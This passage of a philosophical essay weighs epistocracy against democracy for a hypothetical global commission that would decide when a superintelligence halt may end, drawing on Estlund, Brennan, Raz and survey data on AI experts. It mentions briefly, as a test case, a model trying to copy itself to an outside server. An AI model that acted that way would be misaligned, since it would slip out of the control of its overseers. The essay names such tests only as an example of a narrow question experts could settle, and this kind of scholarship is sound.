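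Paul Gunn, in *Against Epistocracy* (2019), points to a strong link between political knowledge and dogmatism, and to the tendency of social scientists to disagree. He considers the case for epistocracy "deeply implausible, at best". Brennan answered in a blog post, *Paul Gunn’s Forthcoming Hatchet Job in Critical Review* (2019). He complains that Gunn attributes to him a crude argument for letting economists rule, and replies that if disagreement among specialists discredits economics, it also discredits political philosophy, including Gunn's own paper and the usual defences of democracy. This is a fair point against Gunn, but it doesn't help the commission much, because a body that commands the whole world needs a stronger justification than a philosopher publishing a controversial theory that binds no one.

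*Political Disagreement and Minimal Epistocracy* (Gibbons, 2021) gives a better answer to Reiss, which is that some politically important facts are uncontroversial, such as what a candidate proposes or how the government divides its budget. A test on these facts could identify better-informed voters even if every claim in social science were in dispute. But Gibbons accepts that this supports only a "minimal" epistocracy of voters. If social science is as controversial as Reiss thinks, there is still no agreed way to choose specialists in it. A similar test about AI could cover which countries make advanced chips, or how much computing a treaty allows. It would identify citizens who follow the news, but it could not show which researcher is right about superintelligence.

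Reiss leaves the commission a little more room, because he accepts that a question may have a true answer once people have fixed the values, the measure, the period and the alternative for comparison. The question "Is it safe to end the halt?" specifies none of these. Experts from rival schools might well agree on whether a given model tried to copy itself to an outside server in 500 specified tests. But the narrower the question, the less its answer helps people decide whether to end the halt.

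### Where the commission could look

No profession covers the commission's whole job. The people with the most relevant knowledge also tend to be the hardest for outsiders to assess.

| Candidates | What they know best | What a layperson can check | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | How AI systems might come to pursue the wrong goals | Whether other teams can repeat their experiments | They have never tested their methods on superintelligence |
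| Company staff | How the strongest unreleased models behave | Very little without access to the models | Their employer controls their pay and their access |
| Forecasters | The odds of events in the next year or two | Their scores on many past questions | The skill may not carry over to events without precedent |
| Security officials | How states cheat, spy and retaliate | Some old cases, since recent ones are often secret | They serve one government |
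| Social scientists | How institutions, markets and the public behave | Whether their past predictions came true | Rival schools disagree about the basics |
| Ethicists | Which risks it is fair to impose, and on whom | Whether their reasoning is consistent | Nothing like an eclipse will ever prove one of them right |

Forecasters do best on Goldman's test, because anyone can look up their scores. Ethicists do worst. A minister can learn a lot from an ethicist about what is at stake, but should hesitate to let one decide, because another equally qualified ethicist may hold the opposite view.

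A mixed panel is the natural answer, but whoever divides up the seats can in effect make the decision. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of alignment researchers would vote to keep the halt and only 30% of the other candidates would. On a panel of 11 with seven alignment researchers, about seven members would probably vote to keep it. With three alignment researchers, only about five would, and the halt would end.

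### Who counts as an expert, and who chooses

Reasonable people will disagree about such a panel, and some critics of epistocracy consider this a moral objection as well as a practical problem. Someone can accept that experts exist and still doubt that the people on a given list are the right ones. If the doubt is reasonable, rule by those people fails Estlund's acceptability requirement, even if the list is correct. A Nigerian engineer, for example, need not be ignorant or unreasonable to think that Washington and Beijing have filled the commission with their own people.

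Viehoff comes to a similar conclusion by asking when someone has reason to adopt a policy of obeying an expert. Roughly, the policy must make up for a weakness in the person's own judgement. Viehoff argues that when citizens hold different values, some will have no reason to adopt such a policy, or different citizens will have reason to obey different experts. Either way, no single expert has authority over them all. For example, someone waiting for a new treatment and someone worried about future generations might do well to follow different experts.

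Defenders of expert rule can reply that some people doubt everything. Gibbons notes that if any disagreement made a matter controversial, the shape of the earth would be controversial. Defenders can say that only reasonable doubts should count, and that a government that waits until nobody reasonable objects to its list may wait too long. This reply works well against people who reject vaccines or climate science, but less well here, because some who doubt the alignment researchers are among the most distinguished computer scientists alive.

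Ministers who can't judge AI experts might ask other experts to choose them. They would then have to decide which experts to ask, perhaps with the help of another group, and so on. Goldman would stop this regress with track records. A few people whose successes anyone can check would vouch for others, who could vouch for others in turn. This works for astronomers, but for AI risk the chain would start with people who have proved themselves on short-term forecasts or laboratory experiments and end with people whose judgements about superintelligence nobody has checked. Experts also tend to recommend people who think as they do, so if the first members were wrong, their successors could easily repeat the mistake.

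An election or appointment by governments can also end the regress. The people who make the final choice may be no better than anyone else at recognising expertise, but others know who is responsible for it.

### How the UN chose its AI panel

Governments appointed the 40 members of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Its *Open Call for Candidates* asked for outstanding expertise in AI or a related field and an interdisciplinary perspective, and promised a balance of regions and genders. Governments could also nominate candidates. The UN barred its own employees and allowed at most two members from any one country or employer.

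In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named three bodies that reviewed candidates for the UN's scientific panel on AI: the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital technology office and the UN's education, science and culture agency, UNESCO. After the review, he recommended 40 candidates, and the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, appointed them. The members' terms run from February 2026 to February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. They serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments.

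This procedure stops the regress quickly, because UN officials judge the applicants and governments approve the result. The limit of two per employer also helps with Goldman's problem of followers, since it prevents one company or university from filling the panel with like-minded colleagues. The limit of two per country is harder to defend as a way to find the best judges, since the United States is home to most of the leading AI companies but can have no more than 5% of the seats. The UN gave up some expertise to get a panel that most countries would listen to. The open call did not require candidates to have a good forecasting record.

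That bargain may be sensible for this panel because it only advises. CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the panel's annual report as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so a government that distrusts the members can ignore it. If the panel's 40 members could decide when the world may build superintelligence, governments would fight much harder over who was appointed, and members would find it much harder to keep their promise to serve in a personal capacity.

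## The demographic objection and selection bias

Even if governments managed to fill the commission with the people who know most about advanced AI, those people might share some other trait that made their decisions worse. They would probably also be unrepresentative of the people they ruled, which some philosophers consider unjust no matter how well the commission decides. Both complaints are called the demographic objection to epistocracy, but an answer to one may not answer the other.

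The demographic objection and the concern about selection bias both start from the same surveys of political knowledge. Jason Brennan notes in *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020) that on tests of basic political knowledge in the United States, white people tend to score higher than black people, men higher than women, the rich higher than the poor, and people with jobs higher than the unemployed. If people had to pass such a test to vote, the electorate would be whiter, richer and more male than the country's population.

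### Unfairness to those left out

The fairness complaint is clearest for someone who went to a bad school. That person has already missed out on an education through no fault of their own, and an epistocracy would also take away their political power. A defender can reply that the school and the voting rule are separate matters, or that the exclusion would last only until the schools improved.

*Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* gives a good reason to doubt that the exclusion would be temporary. Once education brings power, educated people lose some of their advantage when others catch up. They can keep others ignorant without plotting to, by leaving existing obstacles in place. After the abolition of slavery in the United States, one legislator objected on these grounds to an educational qualification for voters, saying that a state could adopt it and then fail to teach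 the people it excluded.

Something similar could happen under MIRI's draft treaty. Its ban on teaching and publishing some AI research may be a sensible precaution, but fewer people outside the official bodies would learn enough to challenge them or to qualify for a post. After 20 years, nearly everyone with up-to-date knowledge might have been trained by the institution they were supposed to check.

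Brennan replies that democracies have the same fault. Rich people, men, the middle-aged and ethnic majorities generally vote at higher rates, even in countries such as Australia where voting is compulsory. If a mismatch between voters and the population is unjust in itself, every existing democracy is unjust. He ranks eight systems by how little extra power they give to already advantaged people, and two kinds of epistocracy take the top two places. One is a version of the simulated oracle, in which everybody votes and the government then calculates what the public would have wanted if it were fully informed. The other is his scheme for training voters chosen by lot. Universal suffrage comes third with compulsory voting and fourth with voluntary voting. The expert veto, Mill's plural voting and restricted suffrage all rank lower.

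This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the mismatch alone makes a system unjust. It is weaker against someone who objects to the law shutting people out, because a person who stays home on election day can vote next time without passing a test. The ranking doesn't help the commission either, because the commission most resembles the expert veto, which Brennan places below both forms of universal suffrage. His veto council would at least be open to any citizen who passed the test, whereas most people alive have no realistic chance of becoming an AI safety expert, since the leading companies and universities are in a handful of countries.

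Still, a defender who thinks humanity's survival may depend on the halt will probably accept some unfairness. For that defender, the more damaging complaint is that the commission would decide badly, since its purpose is to make good decisions.

### Biases that nobody can test for

Estlund raises the demographic objection against Mill's proposal to give graduates extra votes, which he considers the hardest form of epistocracy to reject. He grants that a better-educated population would, other things equal, govern itself more wisely, and he thinks it would be unreasonable to deny this. Such an education might include literacy, some history and economics, and some knowledge of how other people in the country live. He also grants that everyone acts in good faith.

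Even if education makes people wiser, it may not follow, as Mill concluded, that the educated should have more votes. Giving more votes to people who already have an education is different from educating a whole population, because those people may differ from everyone else in other ways. Estlund imagines a society in which racists are more likely to seek an education and are still more racist than others after getting one, so that their racism might cancel out everything they had learned.

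An obvious repair is to give extra votes only to a subset of graduates that matches the population in race, class and gender. If some religions were still over-represented, the government could check and correct for that, and then for sexual orientation. But a doubter might still suspect that the corrected group contains too many racists or sexists. No government could realistically test for that, so it could not remove the bias even if the suspicion were true.

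The last doubter in the sequence suspects that something harmful accompanies education and that nobody has noticed it, but doesn't name a specific bias. Estlund's example is that the educated might, for complicated reasons, be more sexually frustrated than other people, come to loathe their own sexuality and rule as irrational puritans. Researchers could now investigate that possibility, but the doubt is about possibilities nobody has thought of.

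None of this shows that graduates judge worse than other people, but Estlund doesn't need to show that. Under his acceptability requirement, the suspicion only has to be reasonable. It is reasonable because people have good historical reasons to be wary when a privileged group claims to be the best judge. Southern states in the US, for example, used literacy tests that kept poor black citizens from voting until Congress banned the tests in 1965. Being impossible to refute would not be enough to make the suspicion reasonable, since many crazy beliefs about ghosts are also impossible to refute.

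The UN limited how many members of its AI panel could come from one country or employer, which is the kind of correction the government makes in this story. A doubter could accept those limits and still suspect that people who choose a career in AI safety are unusually anxious, or unusually fond of grand theories about the future. The doubter may be wrong, but is hardly crazy or vicious.

The argument may prove too much, though. Judges, central bankers and the doctors who approve new drugs surely also differ from other people in ways that nobody has identified. If an unidentified bias defeats a claim to power, it seems to defeat theirs too. Estlund partly accepts this. He is content for judges and legislators to have more power than other people, and for a voter in Rhode Island to count for more in presidential elections than one in New York, but he does not defend these arrangements by claiming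 that anyone is wiser. He also applies the rule to groups that democrats tend to favour, such as victims of injustice. They may understand justice better than others, but their suffering may also have damaged their judgement, so their insight can't justify extra votes. By the same reasoning, patients waiting for a cure could not claim extra seats on the commission on the grounds that they best understand the harm a halt would do.

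### Bias without selfishness

Brennan's longer reply, *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018), argues that the objection depends on questionable assumptions about how people behave. According to the political scientists Ingham and Wiens in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, his main point is that an unrepresentative electorate would most likely go wrong through self-interest, but voters are mostly not self-interested. If so, a whiter and richer electorate would not necessarily govern for the benefit of rich white people.

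But people can be biased without being selfish. Estlund points out that even someone who gives everybody's interests full weight will know some people's interests much better than others'. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* adds that comfortable people may avoid finding out. It cites an experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, in which players divided money between themselves and another person. When players knew what the other person would get, they tended to give up a little of their own money so that the other person got much more. In another version, they didn't know how their choice would affect the other person, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Players then took the better deal for themselves more often, and most of those who acted selfishly had chosen not to click.

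A knowledge test would not detect this, because a person can know an awkward fact and still not think about it when deciding. A company researcher might know in general that the next model could be dangerous without asking to see the worst test results. A safety researcher in California might know that a halt would delay new medicines and never talk to anyone waiting for one.

### Why the knowledgeable may judge no better

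Ingham and Wiens turn the demographic objection into a more general statistical point. Statins reduce the risk of heart disease, but people who take them may still have more heart disease than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people who were already at high risk.

Knowledge could work in the same way. It may improve the judgement of everyone who acquires it, even if they still judge worse, on average, than people without it. This is selection bias, which arises when the factors that lead people to acquire knowledge also affect their judgement in other ways.

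Suppose, for example, that everyone starts with a 60% chance of making the right decision. Knowledge of politics raises that chance by 10 percentage points, and some harmful trait, such as fierce loyalty to a party, lowers it by 20. Among people who bother to learn about politics, 70% have the trait, compared with 10% of everyone else.

| Group | Chance of being right with the trait | Chance of being right without it | Group average |
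|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable people | 50% | 70% | 56% |
| Everyone else | 40% | 60% | 58% |

Knowledge raises a person's chance of being right by ten percentage points whether or not they have the trait, but the knowledgeable group is still right less often than everyone else. If a fifth of the population is knowledgeable, the average citizen is right 57.6% of the time. If a test let only the knowledgeable vote, the average voter would be right 56% of the time.

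For this to happen, the link between knowledge and the trait has to be strong. Let k be the number of points that knowledge adds and t the number that the trait takes away. If a is the share of knowledgeable people with the trait and b is the share of other people with it, the knowledgeable do worse on average when

t × (a − b) > k

With k at 10 and t at 20, the knowledgeable would judge worse than everyone else only if the trait were more than 50 percentage points more common among them. If 30% of them had it, they would be right 64% of the time, still clearly more often than everyone else. So evidence of a mild bias among experts does not show that they judge worse than the public.

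Ingham and Wiens describe two ways knowledge and harmful traits could go together. Some people have more opportunity to learn, usually because of their class, race or parents' education, and these same factors affect how they vote. This can cause trouble even if the knowledgeable aren't prejudiced. Suppose one party has a history of stirring up racial division, and its opponent happens to offer the better policies this year. Members of a racial minority will tend to vote correctly because they distrust the first party. Members of the majority, who are more likely to have been to university, lack this reason and will more often vote incorrectly.

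Motive is the other link between knowledge and harmful traits. Given how little one vote can achieve, Ingham and Wiens ask why anyone studies politics at all. One likely answer is that partisans enjoy reading things that confirm their opinions and want material for arguments. If so, a test of political knowledge would largely select partisans. People without strong loyalties might use the information better, but they have no reason to seek it out.

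This also causes problems for the simulated oracle, which corrects for race, income and other characteristics that a survey can record. Among people who are alike in these respects, some will still get perfect scores and others won't. Whatever explains the difference, perhaps ambition or partisanship, may also affect how they vote. Choosing people at random and then training them avoids the problem, provided that everyone chosen takes the training and votes. In Brennan's version, only those who pass the training can vote, so selection bias can return.

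Ingham and Wiens conclude that nobody has a reason to expect voters in an epistocracy to make better decisions. They do not claim that these voters would make worse ones, so they offer no support for universal suffrage. But they think their conclusion is enough to rule out epistocracy as a practical proposal, since better decisions are its only serious attraction.

"No reason" seems too strong. Suppose a minister is sure that knowledge adds 10 points, and thinks the traits that come with it are equally likely to add 12 points or subtract 12. Knowledgeable people are then either 22 points better than others or 2 points worse, and the minister should expect them to be 10 points better. Not knowing the direction of a bias makes the estimate less certain, but doesn't cancel the benefit of knowledge. To show that the benefit is cancelled, a critic needs some evidence that the bias is harmful,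 such as the partisanship of well-informed voters. Ingham and Wiens are more convincing when they say that a radical change to political institutions needs better support than a favourable guess.

They also explain why their objection doesn't apply to every use of experts. Engineers differ from other people in many ways, but few of these differences affect which of two bridge designs they judge safer. If some engineers own shares in a construction firm, the government can keep them off the panel. An AI panel that ruled only on whether a model had tried to copy itself to an outside server would be in a similar position. A ruling on whether to end the halt depends far more on a person's temperament, politics and hopes for the future, and no government can screen for all of those.

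### Whether democracy has the same problem

Adam Gibbons argues in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* (2025) that this reasoning also counts against democratic reforms. If knowledgeable people can have hidden traits that spoil their judgement, so can everyone else. Someone living under an epistocracy could oppose giving everyone the vote on the grounds that the new voters might share some damaging bias. Opponents of votes for women made similar claims, and Gibbons admits it is troubling that such claims are so hard to refute decisively.

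A present-day example is the proposal to give young people more political power because they have more years ahead of them. They may care more about the distant future, but they may also be less mature, and nobody knows in advance which matters more. Gibbons applies the same doubt to plans to put independent central banks under closer political control, and notes evidence that independent banks have kept inflation lower. Democracies in general have a good record, but that doesn't show that giving power to a particular group will improve decisions.

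If Gibbons is right, the objection mostly favours whatever institutions a country already has. That is a problem for democrats who rely on it, but it doesn't help the case for the commission, which would be at least as novel as any democratic reform. Nobody has experience of ending a worldwide halt on superintelligence, whether by a commission or by a vote of eight billion people. The governments that would otherwise decide have biases too, but voters can remove some of them when those biases show.

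### Who AI experts are

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. The experts had written for or spoken at one of 21 conferences, ranging from technical meetings to events on ethics, government and finance. The experts answered between August and October 2024, so their opinions may well have changed, but the differences between groups are still useful.

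| Opinion in 2024 | Public | All experts | Male experts | Female experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% | 63% | 36% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% | 53% | 30% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% | 81% | 64% |

The experts' overall figures are much closer to the men's than to the women's, which implies that roughly three-quarters of those who answered were men. Too few Black or Hispanic experts replied for the researchers to report their views separately. Pew Research Center, which ran the survey, emailed 7,933 people, and only about 13% of them took part. Pew warns that the results represent only those who responded, and McClain and colleagues add that they did not design the study to measure the makeup of the AI workforce.

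The experts themselves saw a problem with representation. Three-quarters of them thought AI designers take men's perspectives into account at least somewhat well, but only 44% thought the same about women's.

If half of the experts had been women, about 50% of the group would have expected AI to have a positive effect, instead of 56%. The gap between experts and the public would have shrunk from 39 points to about 33, so the shortage of women accounts for only about a sixth of it. Demographics explained similarly little of the gap in Caplan's survey of economists.

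The rest of the gap might come from what AI experts know, from the kind of person who becomes an AI expert, or from the fact that three-quarters of experts expect to gain personally from AI, while 43% of the public expect it to harm them. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations. The same problem arises within the profession. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of university experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts who worked for companies. Company staff may have seen how careful their employers are, or people who distrust AI companies may not apply to work for them.

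Experts and the public do share some concerns about AI. More than half of each group worried that the government would regulate it too little, and 55% of each were highly concerned about biased decisions by AI. So these experts did not support the industry uncritically, even though they expected it to do a lot of good.

The survey reveals much less about the people most likely to sit on the commission. Much research on catastrophic risk takes place at non-profits such as MIRI and METR, but too few people from non-profits replied for McClain and colleagues to report on them separately. A government that balanced a panel using figures for the whole profession could still appoint a very unusual group of safety researchers.

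### How worry and optimism sort people into jobs

Many people first hear the argument that AI could cause human extinction before they choose a career. Those who find it convincing have a strong reason to work on AI safety, and those who find it silly will probably do something else. The field would therefore be full of worried people even if years of studying the subject never changed anyone's mind. Similarly, somebody who expects AI to cure cancer has more reason to build it than somebody who expects it to kill everyone. Colleagues, salaries and reputations can then reinforce the opinions people arrived with.

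Safety researchers would thus tend to give high estimates of danger, and people who build AI low ones, whatever the true danger is. A minister should give agreement within either group less weight than if its members had chosen their jobs at random. Either group could still be right. For example, people may have gone into safety research because they noticed a real danger early.

A tendency to worry also differs from the harmful trait in the worked example, which always made people less accurate. Ingham and Wiens distinguish traits that make people worse at following evidence from traits that happen to push them towards the wrong answer in a particular case. A tendency to worry can be the second kind, because it helps accuracy when the danger is high and hurts it when the danger is low.

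Suppose that knowledgeable people with no inclination either way would be right 70% of the time about whether to continue the halt, and the general public 60%. Suppose also that 70% of safety researchers are inclined towards caution, which makes each of them 20 percentage points more likely to vote to continue. An equal share of company researchers are inclined just as strongly towards building. (These figures are invented too.)

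| Group | Average member is right if the halt should continue | Average member is right if the halt should end |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 84% | 56% |
| Company researchers | 56% | 84% |
| Equal numbers of both | 70% | 70% |
| General public | 60% | 60% |

The safety researchers are more cautious than the public, which makes them better judges if the halt should continue but worse judges if it should end. A minister can't tell whether their caution is a flaw without already knowing whether the halt should continue, which is the question the minister wants them to answer.

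An equal mixture looks safest here only because the two inclinations are equally strong. Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules would also upset the balance, because a company researcher's shares are easy to discover and give a government an obvious reason to exclude that person, while no register of interests lists a safety researcher's fears. A commission that enforced such rules strictly could unintentionally end up with mostly cautious members.

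Even the assumption that each profession leans one way may be mistaken. Some people join AI companies because they are worried about the technology and want to make it safer from inside, and many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are now alarmed. Someone who thought disaster was certain might see no point in working on alignment, so safety research may attract people who believe the problem can be solved, and they could be too quick to accept a solution. But a commission's members would lose their positions when the halt ended, which would give them a reason to find further dangers. These pressures work against each other, and nobody has measured their strength.

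An experiment could help test for selection bias among safety researchers. Its organizers could choose members of the public at random, pay them to study AI risk for several months with teachers from both sides of the debate, and compare their opinions before and after. If most of the volunteers ended up close to the safety researchers' view, that would suggest that knowledge, rather than temperament, explains much of the researchers' worry. If the volunteers' opinions barely changed, the researchers' agreement with each other would look more like a result of who had joined the field. The experiment would not show how dangerous superintelligence is, since the volunteers and their teachers could all be wrong.

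## Whether knowing better gives a right to command

Suppose the volunteers in that experiment ended up agreeing with the safety researchers, and further work removed every other doubt about the commission. Its members judge better than anyone else when the halt can safely end, the governments that appointed them know this, and no hidden bias spoils their judgement. Defenders of epistocracy think the members should then decide. Estlund is willing to grant all this but denies that it gives the members a right to decide.

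### The doctor and the boss

The old comparison between politics and medicine fails at this step because, as Estlund points out, a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent. A surgeon who is certain, and correct, that a stranger on the bus needs an operation still may not force the stranger to have one.

An emergency in AI differs from surgery on an unconscious patient, though a defender of the commission might compare the two. Surgeons operate without asking because the patient can't answer, and they assume the patient would agree. Governments can ask most of humanity, at least if there is time, and some people would refuse.

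In a debate with Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound, an online forum, Estlund described the expert/boss fallacy: "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule." The second sentence doesn't follow from the first without some principle to connect them. One candidate is that whoever actually knows best may make the laws and enforce them. On that principle, whether Catholics had a right to rule would depend only on whether Catholicism was true, and if they were powerful enough, they could answer that question for everybody. Estlund thinks this is plainly wrong, and no better if economists replace the Catholics. The same problem would arise if safety researchers seized the world's AI chips, because only they would have to be satisfied that they knew best.

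The medical comparison is unfair to the commission in one respect, because a patient who refuses treatment mainly risks their own life, while a company that builds superintelligence too early risks everyone's. This difference greatly affects what others may do to the company, but it doesn't give experts a right to rule. Anyone may stop a person who is about to release a plague, even without having studied biology.

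Maring (2022), in *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority*, describes a group facing a disaster too big for any one member, as in a zombie film. Somebody with a plan takes control and gives the right orders, so the others have a moral obligation to do as she says. Many philosophers would conclude that she has authority over them although nobody agreed to it. Maring uses Occam's razor, the principle that an explanation should not assume more than it needs, to argue that all accounts of authority without agreement fail. The group's obligation doesn't seem to need her authority, since blocking the door, for example, would be right even if nobody had ordered it.

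Her mistakes would show whether she had authority as well as good judgement. Suppose she tells the group to block the north door, but one member can see the zombies coming from the south. If she has authority, that member may still have a duty to help at the north door. If the members' only duty is to do what will save them, they have no duty to follow her order when it is wrong. The commission needs a duty to obey even mistaken orders, because it claims that companies must keep to the halt even in a year when ending it would be safe.

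### Why Estlund asks for acceptability

Estlund's acceptability requirement is meant to explain what is missing from the inference from expertise to authority. He asks the reader to imagine that one religion is true, that it has consequences for politics, and that the reader belongs to another. If expertise gave authority, the reader would have to accept rule by whoever followed the true religion. Estlund thinks the reader's lack of consent is a less important obstacle than the reader's doubt that these people are experts, which is neither crazy nor vicious.

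Estlund rejects two simpler rules. Requiring everyone to accept the justification would let Nazis block any decent government. Allowing only people with true beliefs to block a government would permit too much coercion. He says that even if the pope has a direct line to God's will, it does not follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. He therefore counts objections from a range of qualified points of view, even though many of them are mistaken.

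Knowledge still matters on this account. If only fairness mattered, a government could save money by tossing a coin between the candidates, since no one would have more influence than anyone else. Estlund thinks democracy has authority partly because it does better than a coin. He compares it to a jury trial. A jailer must not release a convicted prisoner he privately thinks is innocent, and a neighbour must not punish an acquitted man he thinks is guilty. Verdicts have this force even when they are wrong, because trials have a good enough tendency to be right, and this is recognisable from every qualified point of view. Democracy only has to be the most accurate of the procedures that are acceptable from every qualified point of view. The commission could therefore be more accurate than a vote and still have less authority.

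This objection would no longer apply if every reasonable person in the world accepted the commission's expertise. The reasons for the commission's rule must be acceptable to the people it rules, and some of them may reasonably distrust the governments that chose it. So it isn't enough for those governments to know that they chose well.

### Whether anything could meet the requirement

Several philosophers think that Estlund's requirement is either too weak to rule out epistocracy or so strong that it rules out every government. The requirement itself helps decide who may hold power, so presumably it too must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. But a thoughtful Platonist who believes that the wise should rule will reject it. Estlund can consistently say that anyone who rejects the requirement is unqualified, but then it gives the Platonist no reason to change their mind. Viehoff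 considers it at least unclear whether there is a principled way to separate qualified from unqualified views.

The requirement may be too weak because it ignores unqualified objections, however many people hold them. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Estlund on Epistocracy* that it doesn't block every form of the epistocratic argument. His example is a country where almost everyone is a Nazi. The few who aren't Nazis know better, and the majority's objections don't count, so the requirement doesn't prevent the few from ruling. He also describes systems milder than Plato's, such as one that gives teachers' votes more weight on education and judges' votes more weight on criminal justice. Each citizen could be an expert on some issues and a subject on others, which is hard to call despotism. Neither case helps the commission much. Many people who would object to a long halt, such as patients waiting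 for a cure, are not like the Nazis in his example, and a citizen whom the commission overrules on AI gets no extra say on anything else.

Mulligan argues in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* that the requirement is too strong. He proposes a "viability constraint", under which an objection to one system is unsound if it would also defeat every other plausible system. Estlund's demographic argument, that a reasonable person might suspect experts of some hidden bias, seems to fail this test because similar suspicions would also rule out democracy. A reasonable person might suspect that voters' prejudices outweigh the advantage of their numbers, and could cite studies which found that racism cost Barack Obama many votes in 2008.

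Estlund answers that epistocracy needs a justification that equal voting does not. Unequal suffrage permanently places some people under the rule of others by law, while a person who loses one majority vote may win the next. If nobody can supply that justification, equality is the default. Mulligan replies that if the burden of justification falls on whoever wants power over others, the default should be anarchy. Democracies also contain federal agencies whose rules bind everybody and whose officials need not do what citizens ask. Mulligan sees three ways out: concluding that no government is legitimate, giving up the requirement that rule be acceptable to every reasonable person, or defining "reasonable" more strictly, so that an objection needs at least some evidence behind it. Mulligan prefers the last.

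A stricter definition would be an improvement and would weaken the most speculative doubts about the commission. But Mulligan's reply about federal agencies is less convincing when applied to the commission, because a president can replace the head of an agency and a legislature can abolish it, while the commission's members answer to nobody. Their position comes very close to the permanent ruling relationship that Estlund describes, much closer than that of Mill's graduates with their extra votes. Mulligan is surely right, however, that denying power to one body still leaves people subject to the power of others. Without a halt, the directors of a few companies decide what risk eight billion people will run, and many reasonable people object to that.

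Lippert-Rasmussen has a different reason for resisting the step from knowledge to authority, which applies even if everybody agrees on who the experts are. The options open to a ruler depend partly on how the ruler was chosen. People may work harder to carry out a decision they helped make, even if they would have liked to obey the experts just as diligently. Suppose the commission knows a 12-year halt would be best but can get only half-hearted inspections for it, while elected governments would choose a nine-year halt and their citizens would make it work. The nine-year halt would then have the better result, even though it is the worse choice on paper. This objection depends on the facts of the case, and it would not apply to a commission that people were happy to help.

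### When refusing consent would be wrong

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, Estlund accepts that people can have authority over others who never consented. He starts from the fact that we have some duties without agreeing to them, such as the duty to help someone in need. Many people think a duty to obey is different and can only come from consent. Estlund argues that a refusal can be void when it is morally wrong, just as consent can be void, for example when someone extracts it by threats. If it would have been wrong to refuse, the person is under authority as if they had agreed, which Estlund calls normative consent. His example is a society with no criminal courts where a group devises a system of jury trials. He thinks refusing to accept the system would be wrong, so it has authority even over people whom nobody asked.

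A defender of the commission could argue that it would be just as wrong to refuse a body that keeps the world from destroying itself. This may be the best argument for someone who wants more than advice from the experts but can't get everyone's agreement. But it rests mainly on the wrongness of refusing, not on the experts' knowledge. Estlund's juries have authority partly because all qualified points of view can see that they work, so a disputed commission would still lack the agreement it needs. Critics also doubt the idea of normative consent itself. Edmundson (2011) argues that theories of this kind share too few of the virtues of actual consent to justify political obligation, and *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* denies that normative consent can establish political authority at all.

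### Raz and authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, which he calls the service conception, is that authority can help people do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, identifies three conditions that an authority must clearly meet:

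- People would act more in line with the reasons that already apply to them if they tried to follow its directives than if they didn't.
- The matter is one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.
- The directives come from an attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to the people who must obey.

An avalanche forecaster orders a slope closed, and a skier who wants to get home alive can't judge snow. On Raz's view, the order replaces the skier's own weighing of the reasons for and against skiing, rather than being one more reason to weigh alongside the sunshine and fresh powder. This can be sensible when the forecaster is the better judge. If the forecaster is right about a slope 90% of the time, the skier is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, then exactly one of them is right 34% of the time. These are the cases where they disagree,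 and the forecaster is right in 27 of every 34, or 79%. A skier who obeys only when the order seems correct loses the main benefit of having a forecaster.

This is a much better argument for the commission than simply claiming that experts should rule, because it explains why knowing better might produce a duty to obey. The head of an AI company has a strong moral reason not to kill everyone. If the commission judges the danger better, the head will act on that reason more reliably by obeying. Raz also gives consent only a small role in justifying authority. By Kirby's account, consent can at most make the difference for a regime that already almost meets the conditions. If Raz is right, the world's lack of consent hardly counts against the commission.

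But his conditions are stricter than they look. Because the commission must weigh its subjects' own reasons, it would lose its authority if it prolonged the halt to protect its members' jobs, or if it counted the risk of extinction but ignored people dying of curable diseases. It can also have more authority over some people than over others. A leading researcher at an AI company may judge the danger about as well as the commission does, and would then gain little by obeying it. The commission's claim to authority therefore seems weakest over the people it most needs to bind, those most able to build superintelligence. Its defender can answer that money and rivalry distort even a brilliant researcher's judgement, and that the researcher's company may build superintelligence only because it fears that another company will. Both are good reasons to give an outside body the final decision, though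 the second concerns coordination more than knowledge.

Other critics think Raz's account leaves out the relationship between rulers and ruled. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the authority of democratic decisions can't rest entirely on how sound they tend to be. If it did, a body of experts with a better record could replace a parliament without any loss to the citizens.

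### Viehoff's reply

Someone who obeys an expert because their own judgement is poor still has to use that judgement to decide whom to obey. Viehoff argues that obedience helps only if it doesn't bring back the weakness it was supposed to correct. Suppose that a person would be right 60% of the time alone and can follow one of two rivals, who are right 80% and 40% of the time. If q is the chance of picking the better one, the person who obeys will be right with probability

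0.8 × q + 0.4 × (1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.4 × q

This is more than 60% only if q is more than one half. A person who can't tell the rivals apart gains nothing by obeying, even though one of them is much more reliable.

In this version of the story, governments know who the experts are and assume that everyone else can find out too. This works for technical questions. In Viehoff's example, people who can't make shoes can still judge a shoemaker by whether the shoes fit. Moral judgement has no equivalent test, because people can check someone's past moral decisions only against their own moral views. So people with different values may have reason to follow different experts, even if the commission's members do have the best moral judgement in the world.

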